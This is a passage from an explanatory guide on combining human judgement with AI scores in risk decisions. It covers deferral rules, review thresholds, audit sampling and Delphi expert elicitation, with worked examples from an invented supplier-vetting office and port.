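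To explain the variation, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that went with better or worse results. Experiments in which people and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different sub-tasks, had better results than the others, whether the combination was compared with people alone (p = 0.005) or with the better of people alone and AI alone (p = 0.031). This is some evidence for splitting the work instead of having both do all of it. But the researchers tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty features with no effect would appear significant by chance. The features also overlap, so the experiments that divided the labour may have differed in other ways. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and want controlled experiments to follow it up.

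The review was largely automated. AI agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the 2,403 that looked relevant and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company recheck random samples of 30. It matched 90% of the agents' screening decisions and 83% of their decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. However, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in nearly 10% of all papers, and two AI models can misread an experiment in the same way. The review also included only peer-reviewed work in English. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. The loss relative to the better of people or AI alone seems more robust. Removing 8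 outliers from the 54 experiments shrank it from −0.35 to −0.20.

A more basic limit for risk management is that the review excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which include many risk scores. The same team's earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is closer to the subject. It pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of these experiments used simpler systems from before today's language models. As in the later review, people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23). On tasks that required a numerical answer, as risk scoring does, the loss was 0.81, although only 24 effects support that figure.

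In the 2024 review, how well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI also got 73% right, but people got 81%, and people with the AI 90%. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the team hypothesizes that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people who checked facts with an AI also did worse than the AI alone, getting 66% right compared with its 70%.

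An office with a good model can still have good reason to keep its analysts. Where the law requires a person to decide, people working with AI should be compared with people working alone, and the AI usually helps them. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that people can be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. If the invented office's analysts wrongly refused ten sellers of paper clips but stopped one maker of faulty brakes, their accuracy would look poor, but the manufacturer would still benefit from having them.

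### Averaging the two estimates

Instead of letting the analyst weigh the score in her head, the office can ask her for an estimate before she sees it and then average the two numbers. Suppose neither is biased, the analyst's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_a$, the model's have $\sigma_m$, and the errors correlate at $\rho$. The error variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_m^2+2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_m}{4}$$

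Suppose that in the invented office the analyst's errors have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and the model's 4. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the two estimates has an error variance of (36 + 16)/4 = 13 and a standard deviation of 3.6, so it is more accurate than either estimate alone. If the errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the analyst and the model rely on the same accounts, the variance is 19 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so the office would do better to use the model alone. The best possible weighting, with only a seventh of the weight on the analyst, would reduce the standard deviation to 3.9, which is only slightly better than the model's 4.

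So averaging is worth the effort mainly when the analyst knows things that the model doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar result for people who mentally combine the AI's output with their own knowledge. If they double-count the information they share with the AI, then above some level of AI ability, the AI alone outperforms the person, whether or not the person uses it. When the overlap is severe, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the unaided person. If people combined information perfectly, the AI alone would never be the best choice in the paper's model because the person would always add something, although in practice that contribution may be worth less than the person's time.

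An office can test this on past files. It squares the difference between each estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 if the supplier failed and 0 if it survived, then compares the averages for the model, the analyst and the two combined.

### From rejection to deferral

To split the work by case, the office needs a rule for which cases a person should see. C. K. Chow derived the classic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and rejecting a case, which leaves it for somebody else, carries a penalty of $t$. If the machine's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty for giving it is $1-p$, so the machine should reject the case whenever $1-p > t$. For example, if an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, then $t = 0.1$ and the machine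 should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

Chow's rule puts the same price on every rejected case and ignores whether the person who gets it will do any better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel dealt with this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), an early paper on what researchers call learning to defer. The system learns from past human judgements as well as from outcomes, so that it can estimate who is more likely to be right. In a simple version, it passes on a case when

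$$P(\text{person right}) - c > P(\text{model right})$$

where $c$ is the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the cost of an error. Let $c$ be 0.05 and suppose that an analyst in the invented office is right about 60% of start-ups and 99% of exporters. A start-up that the model has a 70% chance of getting right should stay with the model, because 0.55 is less than 0.70. An exporter that the model has a 92% chance of getting right should go to her, because 0.94 is more than 0.92. Chow's rule with a threshold of 90% would have done the opposite in both cases.

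In 2023, Hemmer and colleagues tested a fixed division of labour between people and an AI, one of only three such experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues found for their 2024 review. The AI was trained to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. It classified the images on which it was likely to be more confident than the person, and the person classified the rest. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But a fixed division doesn't always help. In another of the three experiments, people edited AI-drafted summaries, which scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone.

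An office with five analysts must also decide which analyst gets the case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method for this on a set of images that people had already labelled. The researchers sorted the labels into three groups, treated each group as an expert, and added noise so that each expert was knowledgeable about only four of the ten kinds of image. Their method learned to send images to the more suitable experts. They compared it with a simple rule that kept any case with a confidence of at least 50% and sent the rest to an expert at random. An office that knows its analysts' specialities would not assign files at random, so the comparison makes the method look better than it might in practice. The test also didn't involve live reviewers, who get tired or change their minds.

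### A test of the alternatives on one task

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared several arrangements on the same task. In 2024, online participants in the United States judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with a payment for each correct answer. They could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities. They used the judgements of 1,501 people to work out which cases to automate, then tested the arrangements on new participants, with these results:

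| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |
| Formula that combines the AI's probability with people's estimates | 75.3% |

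When people saw the AI's probability, the AI alone decided the statements it gave less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true. People decided the rest, where they could improve on its judgement. For example, they were right 62% of the time on statements that the AI put at 50%. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to copy it, but they gave their own judgement too much weight.

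Deferral did almost as well as the formula. The researchers applied the formula afterwards, to estimates from people who had already seen the AI's probability, and they warn that people who know their number will be combined with another might exaggerate it. For example, an analyst who wants a final figure of 10% and expects the model to give 4% could get it from a simple average by writing 16%. Since the formula improved so little on deferral, deferral looks like the better choice for this task.

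How much work should go to people depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements that people should decide would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the advantage of deferral over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. These predictions are based on the 2024 participants' responses, not a new trial, but they suggest that an office should redo its allocation whenever it changes its model.

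All the deferral rules here need confidence figures that match actual accuracy. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models mostly output confidence figures of 80% to 100%, whether or not their answers were right. With those figures, an office that deferred every case below 80% would have deferred almost none. Agarwal and colleagues point to a fairly easy remedy, which is to replace each figure with the frequency observed in a sample of cases with known outcomes.

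The participants were amateurs, not risk experts, and the experiment treated both kinds of error as equally bad, so the cut-offs of 33% and 69% do not apply to most risk decisions. A statement with a 1% chance of being true was an easy case for the AI, but a supplier with a 1% chance of failing may be exactly the one to examine.

### Working out the threshold

In the invented office, a review by an analyst costs €200 and a serious failure costs €50,000. The office estimates that a review averts 40% of that loss on average, because the analyst sometimes spots the problem and asks for a deposit or finds a second source. A review of a supplier that would have failed therefore saves €20,000. If $c$ is the cost of a review, $L$ the loss from a failure and $a$ the share of the loss that a review averts, a review pays when the probability of failure is above

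$$p^* = \frac{c}{aL} = \frac{200}{0.4 \times 50{,}000} = 1\%$$

Reviewing the 400 suppliers above the line costs €80,000 and should save €940,000 (47 × €20,000). Reviewing the 600 below it would cost €120,000 and save only €60,000, so the office should clear them without review and accept about 3 failures a year among them. It can't call these failures mistakes in the process, since it chose to accept them.

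The threshold depends on the estimates behind it, so whoever approves it is also approving them. The least certain is probably the 40% of the loss that reviews are assumed to avert. If they avert only 20%, the threshold doubles to 2%. The loss also differs between suppliers. A maker of brake parts whose failure would cost €500,000 is worth reviewing above a probability of 0.1%, so a single threshold of 1% is too high for that supplier and too low for the seller of paper clips. It would be better to rank suppliers by the expected saving, $p \times a \times L$, and review those for which it exceeds €200.

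The €200 figure assumes that an analyst is available. If the five analysts can manage only 300 reviews a year, each extra review displaces another, so the office should choose the 300 with the largest expected savings. Researchers call experts with a queue "congested", and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) is one of several recent papers on deferring to them.

### Checking the cases that nobody reviews

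If the model understated the risk of the 600 cleared suppliers threefold, their true average risk would be 1.5%, and 9 of them would fail instead of 3, adding €300,000 in losses. Reviewing all 600 would then cost €120,000 and save €180,000. The office could do better still by lowering the review threshold to a score of 0.33%, which would correspond to a true risk of 1%. But it would keep clearing these suppliers until it had evidence that the scores were wrong.

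As a safeguard, analysts can review a random sample of the cleared suppliers. In a sample of 60 a year, they should expect 0.3 failures if the model is right and 0.9 if the true failure rate is three times the model's estimate. Even at the higher rate, there is a 40% chance that none of the 60 will fail, so finding no failures is weak evidence that the rate is low.

Counting the failures among all 600 works better, and it takes little effort because bankruptcies are easy to notice. If the office investigates whenever it counts 6 or more in a year, it will raise a false alarm about one year in twelve and catch the threefold error about 88% of the time. If it instead counts over two years and investigates at 11 or more, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 4% and the chance of catching the error rises to about 97%. A customs service can't do this, because it may never find out about smuggled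 goods in the containers it lets through unopened. It would have to open about 600 randomly chosen containers to learn as much as the office learns from one year's count.

Random checks are still worthwhile in the office because an analyst can find problems that are much more common than failures and show up sooner. Suppose the software has attached the wrong company's accounts to 10% of the cleared files. A sample of 60 should turn up about six of these, and the chance of missing them all is about 0.2%. If the model is right, the checks would cost €12,000 a year and save about €6,000 directly, so the office would pay a net €6,000 to test it. If the risk is three times as high, the same checks would save €18,000, which is €6,000 more than they cost.

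The software should draw the sample, since analysts would tend to pick files that already look odd. It can draw makers of brake parts more often than sellers of paper clips, as long as the office records each supplier's chance of selection and corrects for it when estimating the overall error rate. The 400 reviewed suppliers can't replace these checks because they have higher scores, and once an analyst has demanded a deposit or dropped a supplier, the office can no longer observe what would have happened if she had not intervened.

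The count and the sample can show that a model is slowly becoming outdated. They are much less useful when conditions change suddenly, because the office has already signed the contracts by the time the failures appear. In that case, the office has to ask people what they expect to happen.

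## Running a Delphi study where data are missing

Many of the invented office's suppliers ship through one port. The port has not closed in the years the office's records cover, so the scoring model has had no closures to learn from, but the dockers' contract runs out soon and a strike looks possible. The office could ask seven people who know the port how likely a closure is. If they discussed it in a meeting, whoever spoke first or had the most senior job would tend to sway the others. In the Delphi method, the experts instead estimate alone, read an anonymous summary of everyone's estimates and reasons, and then estimate again.

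Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US air force, described the method in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), about ten years after their experiment. Seven experts, four of them economists, estimated from a Soviet planner's viewpoint how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. Their estimates narrowed from a range of 50 to 5,000 bombs to a range of 167 to 360. These estimates have never been checked against a real outcome, a problem shared by much of the evidence on Delphi.

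Most later studies keep the same basic procedure. Each expert first makes an estimate independently, so the office learns what all seven think before any of them hears the others. The experts stay anonymous to one another, though not to the facilitator who runs the study, so a junior analyst can contradict a director and the director can change his mind without losing face. The facilitator controls the feedback, passing on numbers and arguments but not job titles. The experts then revise their estimates, and a statistical summary such as the median serves as the group's estimate, which no expert has to agree with.

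### Wording the question

"How likely is disruption at the port?" is a poor question because no later event could settle it. One expert may picture a one-day walkout and another a month without ships. The office could ask instead: "What is the probability that, between 1 January and 31 March, the port will unload no container ships for seven days in a row, according to the port authority's log?" This version specifies a period, a threshold and a source. The office should also tell the experts about any assumptions they should make, such as that the current strike law stays in force.

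In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help, if a given hacking exercise was the hardest one the model could solve. During the workshop, the experts wanted to know how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. The researchers later dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the question. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) clarified how reliable the model had to be by defining "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten.

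Experts should give their answers as numbers. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of when expert judgements of safety risk are valid, Rae and Alexander (2017) warn that people read phrases such as "medium likelihood" very differently, so two experts can choose the same words and mean different risks.

A question can be split between specialists. A labour lawyer could estimate the chance of a strike, and a port manager the chance that a strike would stop all unloading for a week. If they say 30% and one in three, the estimated chance of a week-long closure caused by a strike is 10%. Each specialist answers only what they know about, but the estimate leaves out other causes, such as storms and cyberattacks, which an expert asked about closures in general might have included. Rae and Alexander find the evidence on splitting mixed.

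Some values are also harder to estimate than others. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or of attacks per year, than about probabilities, partly because only probabilities are capped at 100%. Still, if the office also asks how many days a closure would last, it should expect widely varying estimates and plan for them.

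### Choosing and briefing the panel

Seven shipping agents would mostly know the same things and probably make the same mistakes. The office would do better with people who understand different ways a port can close, such as someone who has negotiated with the dockers' union, a harbour pilot, and a lawyer who knows when the government can order strikers back to work. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), a set of principles by Gene Rowe and George Wright, recommends mixed panels of 5 to 20 members.

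Reputation is a weak basis for choosing panel members. Rae and Alexander argue that experts deserve special weight only where they understand the local mechanism that causes the event. Rare events give experts little feedback, but long experience can still make them more confident. In research that the review cites, experts who had to go beyond their data gave narrower ranges than lay people but were no more accurate. A panel can also be too large. In a study of online fantasy football, larger groups made better predictions up to a point, after which each extra member added more noise than information.

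Everyone on the panel should get the same briefing, with records of past closures at similar ports, the state of the wage talks and the relevant law. But if the briefing spends six pages on strikes and one line on storms, people will tend to give strikes too much weight. A number in the briefing can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Murray and colleagues told their experts that the criminals' chance of success without a language model was 25%. For the easiest exercise, six of the seven first estimates fell between 25% and 35%. The experts may have stayed close to 25% because such an easy exercise proved little, but the study cannot separate that from anchoring. Asking experts for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess reduces the effect, as does letting them look for some of the information themselves.

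Giving experts feedback on practice questions with known answers also helps. According to Rae and Alexander, it reduces systematic over- and underestimation and makes experts less overconfident, though most of that research did not involve forecasts.

The facilitator can test whether people are reading the briefing critically by planting false figures in it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities after secretly falsifying three of them, along with the supporting arguments. He objected to all three. The trial involved only one person, but an office could easily repeat it, provided it corrects the false figures before anyone uses them.

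### Rounds, feedback and stopping

The seven experts' estimates for the port, which like the rest of the office are invented, look like this:

| | Estimates | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2, 5, 5, 8, 10, 20, 40% | 8% | 12.9% | 38 points |
| Round 2 | 5, 6, 8, 10, 10, 15, 25% | 10% | 11.3% | 20 points |

Between the rounds, the facilitator sent everyone the seven figures and the reasons for them. The expert who estimated 40% had written that the union had been saving for a strike since the spring, and the expert who estimated 2% had written that the government could order dockers back to work within 48 hours. Reasons seem to matter. In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright found that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

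The median rose while the mean fell, because the lower estimates went up a little and the highest came down a lot. Suppose extra stock would cost €30,000 and avert half of a €500,000 loss if the port closed. By the same calculation as for supplier reviews, buying it pays when the probability of closure is above 12% (30,000 / 250,000). After round 1 the mean is above 12% and the median is below it, so the choice of summary decides whether the office buys the stock. The office should make that choice before it sees any estimates, so that nobody can pick the summary that gives the answer they want. The median is safer when an extreme estimate might be careless or strategic, while the mean makes more sense when the expert who gave that estimate may know something the others don't. The mean is also the natural choice if the office thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. After round 2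 both are below 12%, but whoever makes the decision should know that two of the seven experts' estimates are still above it.

Delphi studies commonly run two or three rounds. More rounds take more time and lose participants. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study usually takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

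The plan should also include a rule for stopping. For the port, it could be to stop once a round moves the median by less than 1 point, and after round 3 in any case. The median has just moved by 2 points, so a third round is due. Under this rule, the study can end when the answers are stable, even if the experts disagree. If none of the seven experts had changed their estimates, the office should also have stopped, and reported that informed people put the risk anywhere from 2% to 40%. A facilitator who keeps going until people agree will usually get agreement, because the dissenters tire first. In *Defining Consensus* (2014), Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies. Researchers had announced a consensus in 86 of them, but had set a threshold for it beforehand in only 42 of those.

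### Discussing the estimates, or weighting the experts

Two well-known methods each change a different part of this basic procedure. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates so that participants can clarify the wording, share evidence and test arguments. They do not try to reach a consensus. The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, usually with equal weights. The discussion makes the process less anonymous, but participants find out much faster if they have understood the question differently.

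IDEA also asks each expert four things: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the first two. Because experts choose their own confidence, the facilitator has to put their intervals on a common scale. With lowest value $L$, highest value $U$, best guess $B$, stated confidence $C$ and a common level $S$, the usual formulas are

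$$L' = B - (B-L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B + (U-B)\frac{S}{C}$$

Suppose one of the port experts gives a best guess of 10% and an interval of 4 to 16%, with 60% confidence. To convert this to an 80% interval, the facilitator multiplies the 6-point distance on each side by 80/60 to get 8 points, so the interval becomes 2 to 18%. The formula assumes that width grows in proportion to confidence. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the 80% interval would be about 1 to 19%, so the formula's interval would be slightly too narrow. The formula can also produce impossible values. An interval of 1 to 8% around 3%, held with 50% confidence, would start at −0.2% after rescaling to 80%, and the facilitator would have to cut it off at zero.

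Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four questions on epidemiologists and ecologists. The experts' intervals, scaled to 80% confidence, contained the true value 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies that used other formats.

Roger Cooke's "classical model" leaves out the discussion and gives the experts unequal weights. Each expert first answers a set of test questions, or seed questions, whose answers the facilitator knows and the experts do not. The office could ask how many days various ports lost to strikes in 2019. For each question, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of being below, a middle value, and one that it has a 5% chance of being above. These three values divide the scale into four parts, and the truth should fall into them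 in the proportions $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. If it actually falls into them in proportions $s$ over $N$ questions, the calibration score is

$$P\!\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. The expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

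Experts' weights can differ greatly. Suppose two port experts each answer ten test questions. For the first expert, the true value falls into the four parts 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, so it is outside the outer limits once, and the calibration score is 0.68. For the second, the counts are 3, 2, 3 and 2, so the true value is outside the limits on half the questions, and the score is 0.014. Even if the second expert's narrow ranges resulted in twice the first expert's information score, the first expert would have about 24 times the weight.

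Whether to trust those weights depends on what the test questions measure. In Rae and Alexander's account of the dispute, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that the questions mostly measure skill at expressing probabilities. A port manager who knows a great deal but gives ranges that are too narrow could receive less weight than a statistician who knows little but gives suitably wide ones. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason why good calibration on the test should not carry over to the real questions.

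Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, computed experts' weights from some of the test questions in 33 studies and tested them on the rest. The weighted panels were less well calibrated than equally weighted ones but gave much narrower ranges, and they scored better in 26 of the studies on an index that multiplies calibration by narrowness. However, Cooke is judging his own method, on an index that follows the method's logic, and he could only check the weights against other test questions. The weights also make little difference in some cases. In a well-known study of sea-level rise that Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, the weighted and equally weighted medians for 2050 under strong warming were close.

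An office could use both methods, since one structures the experts' discussion and the other determines how their estimates are combined. But ten good test questions about a single port are hard to write, and seven experts is already a small panel without excluding anyone. For this question, IDEA with equal weights seems the better choice.

### Accuracy and conformity

The strongest attack on Delphi came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Harold Sackman judged the method by the standards psychologists apply to their tests. He found vague questions, casually chosen experts and hardly any checks of reliability, and he recommended that organisations drop conventional Delphi until experiments had established its worth. Peter Goldschmidt replied that Sackman had blamed the method for badly run studies. Joseph Coates argued that Delphi's value lay in making participants think about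 a complicated issue and question their assumptions, not in producing reliable figures. That may be true of a study about the distant future, but an office that will buy extra stock if the estimate is 13% but not if it is 11% needs reliable figures.

Fred Woudenberg reviewed the experiments in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) and found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements. He thought that panels reached consensus mainly because the summary of the group's answers put pressure on people to conform. Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), is more favourable. In twelve studies, Delphi groups did better than the average of people who had no contact with one another; they did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two.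 They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

Neither review found Delphi superior to other careful methods, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Counting wins also ignores how large each win was. Many of the experiments used students who answered general-knowledge questions and received only averages as feedback, whereas experts assessing a port would exchange arguments. Rowe and Wright thought a properly run Delphi might do better than these laboratory versions, which is plausible but not well established. The counts do support the view that a second round is usually worth having.

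Two studies provide good evidence of the pressure that worried Woudenberg. Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant asked a panel to rate possible goals for a school of education, then falsely told participants that the panel had given a high rating to a goal it had rated low. Participants raised their own ratings of that goal to well above average. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students estimate facts such as border lengths and crime figures five times each. Students who saw the others' answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's estimate did not get more accurate.

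Feedback can also improve the group's average if the people furthest from the truth change their answers the most. Delphi researchers proposed this decades before Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested it with 1,360 people in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. When everyone had equal influence, the average improved because the more accurate people changed their answers less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group tended to follow that person, whether right or wrong. This favours Delphi's anonymous summary over a meeting with a dominant director. However, the improvement depends on accurate people changing their answers less than others do, and the 2011 experiment suggests this sometimes doesn't happen.

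The office can therefore conclude very little from a smaller spread alone, because a panel can look more certain without having learned anything. If each of the seven port experts had simply moved halfway towards the first-round mean, the range would have shrunk from 38 points to 19, almost exactly as it did in the example, and the mean would have stayed at 12.9%.

The office also can't tell from the revised numbers whether the estimates have improved. Suppose that ports in this position close 3% of the time. The median was 5 points too high in round 1 and is now 7 points too high, and the range of 5 to 25% no longer includes the true rate, because the one expert who was below 3% raised their estimate to join the others. If the true rate is 20%, the median has improved, from 12 points too low to 10, but the mean has got worse. The most useful thing the office can do is keep the first-round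 estimates and ask people why they moved, so that it can separate revisions made for a reason, such as the government's power to order the dockers back, from those made only because everyone else was higher.

### Two panels that converged on different answers

In their malware study, Murray and colleagues followed the IDEA protocol with real experts in a two-hour online workshop. They split the experts into two groups, each with members from the public and private sectors. For each of five hacking exercises, taken in order of difficulty, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five to discuss it within their group, and two and a half to revise the estimate.

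On the fourth exercise, the estimates in Group A went from 40, 55 and 60% to 55, 60 and 60%. In Group B, they went from 32 and 35% to 33% for both experts. The range shrank from 20 points to 5 in Group A and from 3 points to 0 in Group B, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have reported either close agreement on about 58% (Group A) or perfect agreement on 33% (Group B).

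The two groups had settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were too neat to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many problems at once, and doubted that most gangs would know how to use the model well. Both arguments are reasonable, but each group mostly heard only one of them.

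Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average over the five exercises. The gap tended to widen as the exercises got harder, and was only about 1 point on the easiest. The panels were also very small. Two experts had left by the third exercise, leaving three people in one panel and two in the other. The gap on the fourth exercise was already 18 points before anyone discussed it, so much of it must come from who happened to be in which panel. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their figure for each new exercise because it was harder than the last. These caveats do not make a single panel more trustworthy. An office that can recruit ten experts could run two panels of five and compare the results. If they differ by 15 points, the office should bring the two sets of arguments together before it uses either number.

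### The study with 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries to take part in three online rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

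For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. In the later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and anonymous comments, with summaries by a language model, and could revise their answers.

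Without new measures, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4%), and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5%). With practical measures, both fell to 12%, and three other risks also stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. No risk fell below 5%. The experts thought users and the public were most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

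The article does not report how much the ratings changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether feedback changed anyone's mind. Some experts did engage with one another in their comments. One complained that others ignored the part users play in producing toxic content. But experts also got the questionnaire back with their earlier answers already filled in. Although this saved time in such a long survey, it made keeping a rating easier than changing it.

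Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. Dropout on this scale is normal for Delphi, but it can be mistaken for agreement. If the port expert who said 40% had left after round 1, the range would have fallen from 38 points to 18 and the mean from 12.9% to 8.3%, without anyone changing an estimate. A facilitator should compare the round 1 answers of experts who left with those of experts who stayed.

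The definition of consensus shows how easily such a rule can be reported inconsistently. For vulnerability and responsibility, at least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. According to the methods section, more than 60% also had to be exactly on the median, but the figure in the supplementary material is more than 50%.

The probabilities are harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues present them as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Because they are averages, a minority with very high estimates can raise them, as the expert at 40% did for the port, and the experts disagreed most about these extreme outcomes. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Of the 826 experts invited through trackable channels, 20% completed the survey. Everyone rated the risks in their own field, where they may be most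 alarmed. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse catastrophe. One tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million, so comparing the figures cannot show which group is right.

The ranking of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages, though it also depends on how the researchers asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24 when all 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth when the risks were ranked by rated severity.

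The researchers separate two kinds of disagreement that remained at the end. Some experts disagreed about who is exposed to a risk, which better evidence could in theory settle. Others disagreed about whether a company that supplies computing power should be responsible for what others do with it, which is a disagreement of principle like the one among the psychiatrists who rated the language models' answers.

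## Using language models in a Delphi study

The port study needs seven busy people for several rounds, and the office would have to recruit them again after each new development in the wage talks. A language model could reduce that work in three ways. It could gather the evidence for the briefing and summarise the experts' answers between rounds. It could challenge the panel with objections and its own answer. Or the office could replace the panellists with simulated experts by prompting the model to answer first as a harbour pilot, then as a labour lawyer, and so on.

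The office should want much stronger evidence before replacing experts with simulated ones than before using a model only to prepare the briefing. A real harbour pilot can correct a wrong claim about the tides in a briefing, but if simulated experts replace the pilot, nobody on the panel has seen the port.

### Preparing evidence and challenging the panel

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested a way to use a model without replacing the experts. A facilitator who knows the field chooses a set of trusted, mostly public sources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarises them, helps the facilitator write a questionnaire, and answers it as a separate respondent. Six senior experts rate each statement from 1 to 5 and give a reason for each rating. The facilitator then follows up unclear answers, sorts the reasons by type and decides where the panel agrees. There is only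 one round, so the experts never revise their answers after seeing the others', which is a large departure from the usual Delphi method.

The first test used six published expert statements and guidelines on topics such as concussion and back pain. Gemini had to reach its own conclusions from public evidence that predated each document. According to the paper's results section, it fully matched the experts on 38 of 40 conclusions (95%), but the discussion gives the figure as 84% of 32. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the six documents came out between 2012 and 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model may have learned their conclusions in training. Telling it to use only older sources would not undo that.

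For the second test, six sleep clinicians and Gemini rated 20 statements about insomnia. Gemini matched the majority position (agree, neutral or disagree) on 19 of them. The statements came from an earlier study whose recommendations had needed 75% agreement, so a respondent who agreed with everything might also have scored well. The one mismatch was about a newer class of sleeping drugs. Gemini endorsed them without reservation because of their short-term results, while the clinicians gave mixed ratings and were cautious about the long-term data. The clinicians also often gave reasons based on experience or on what is practical, which Gemini never did.

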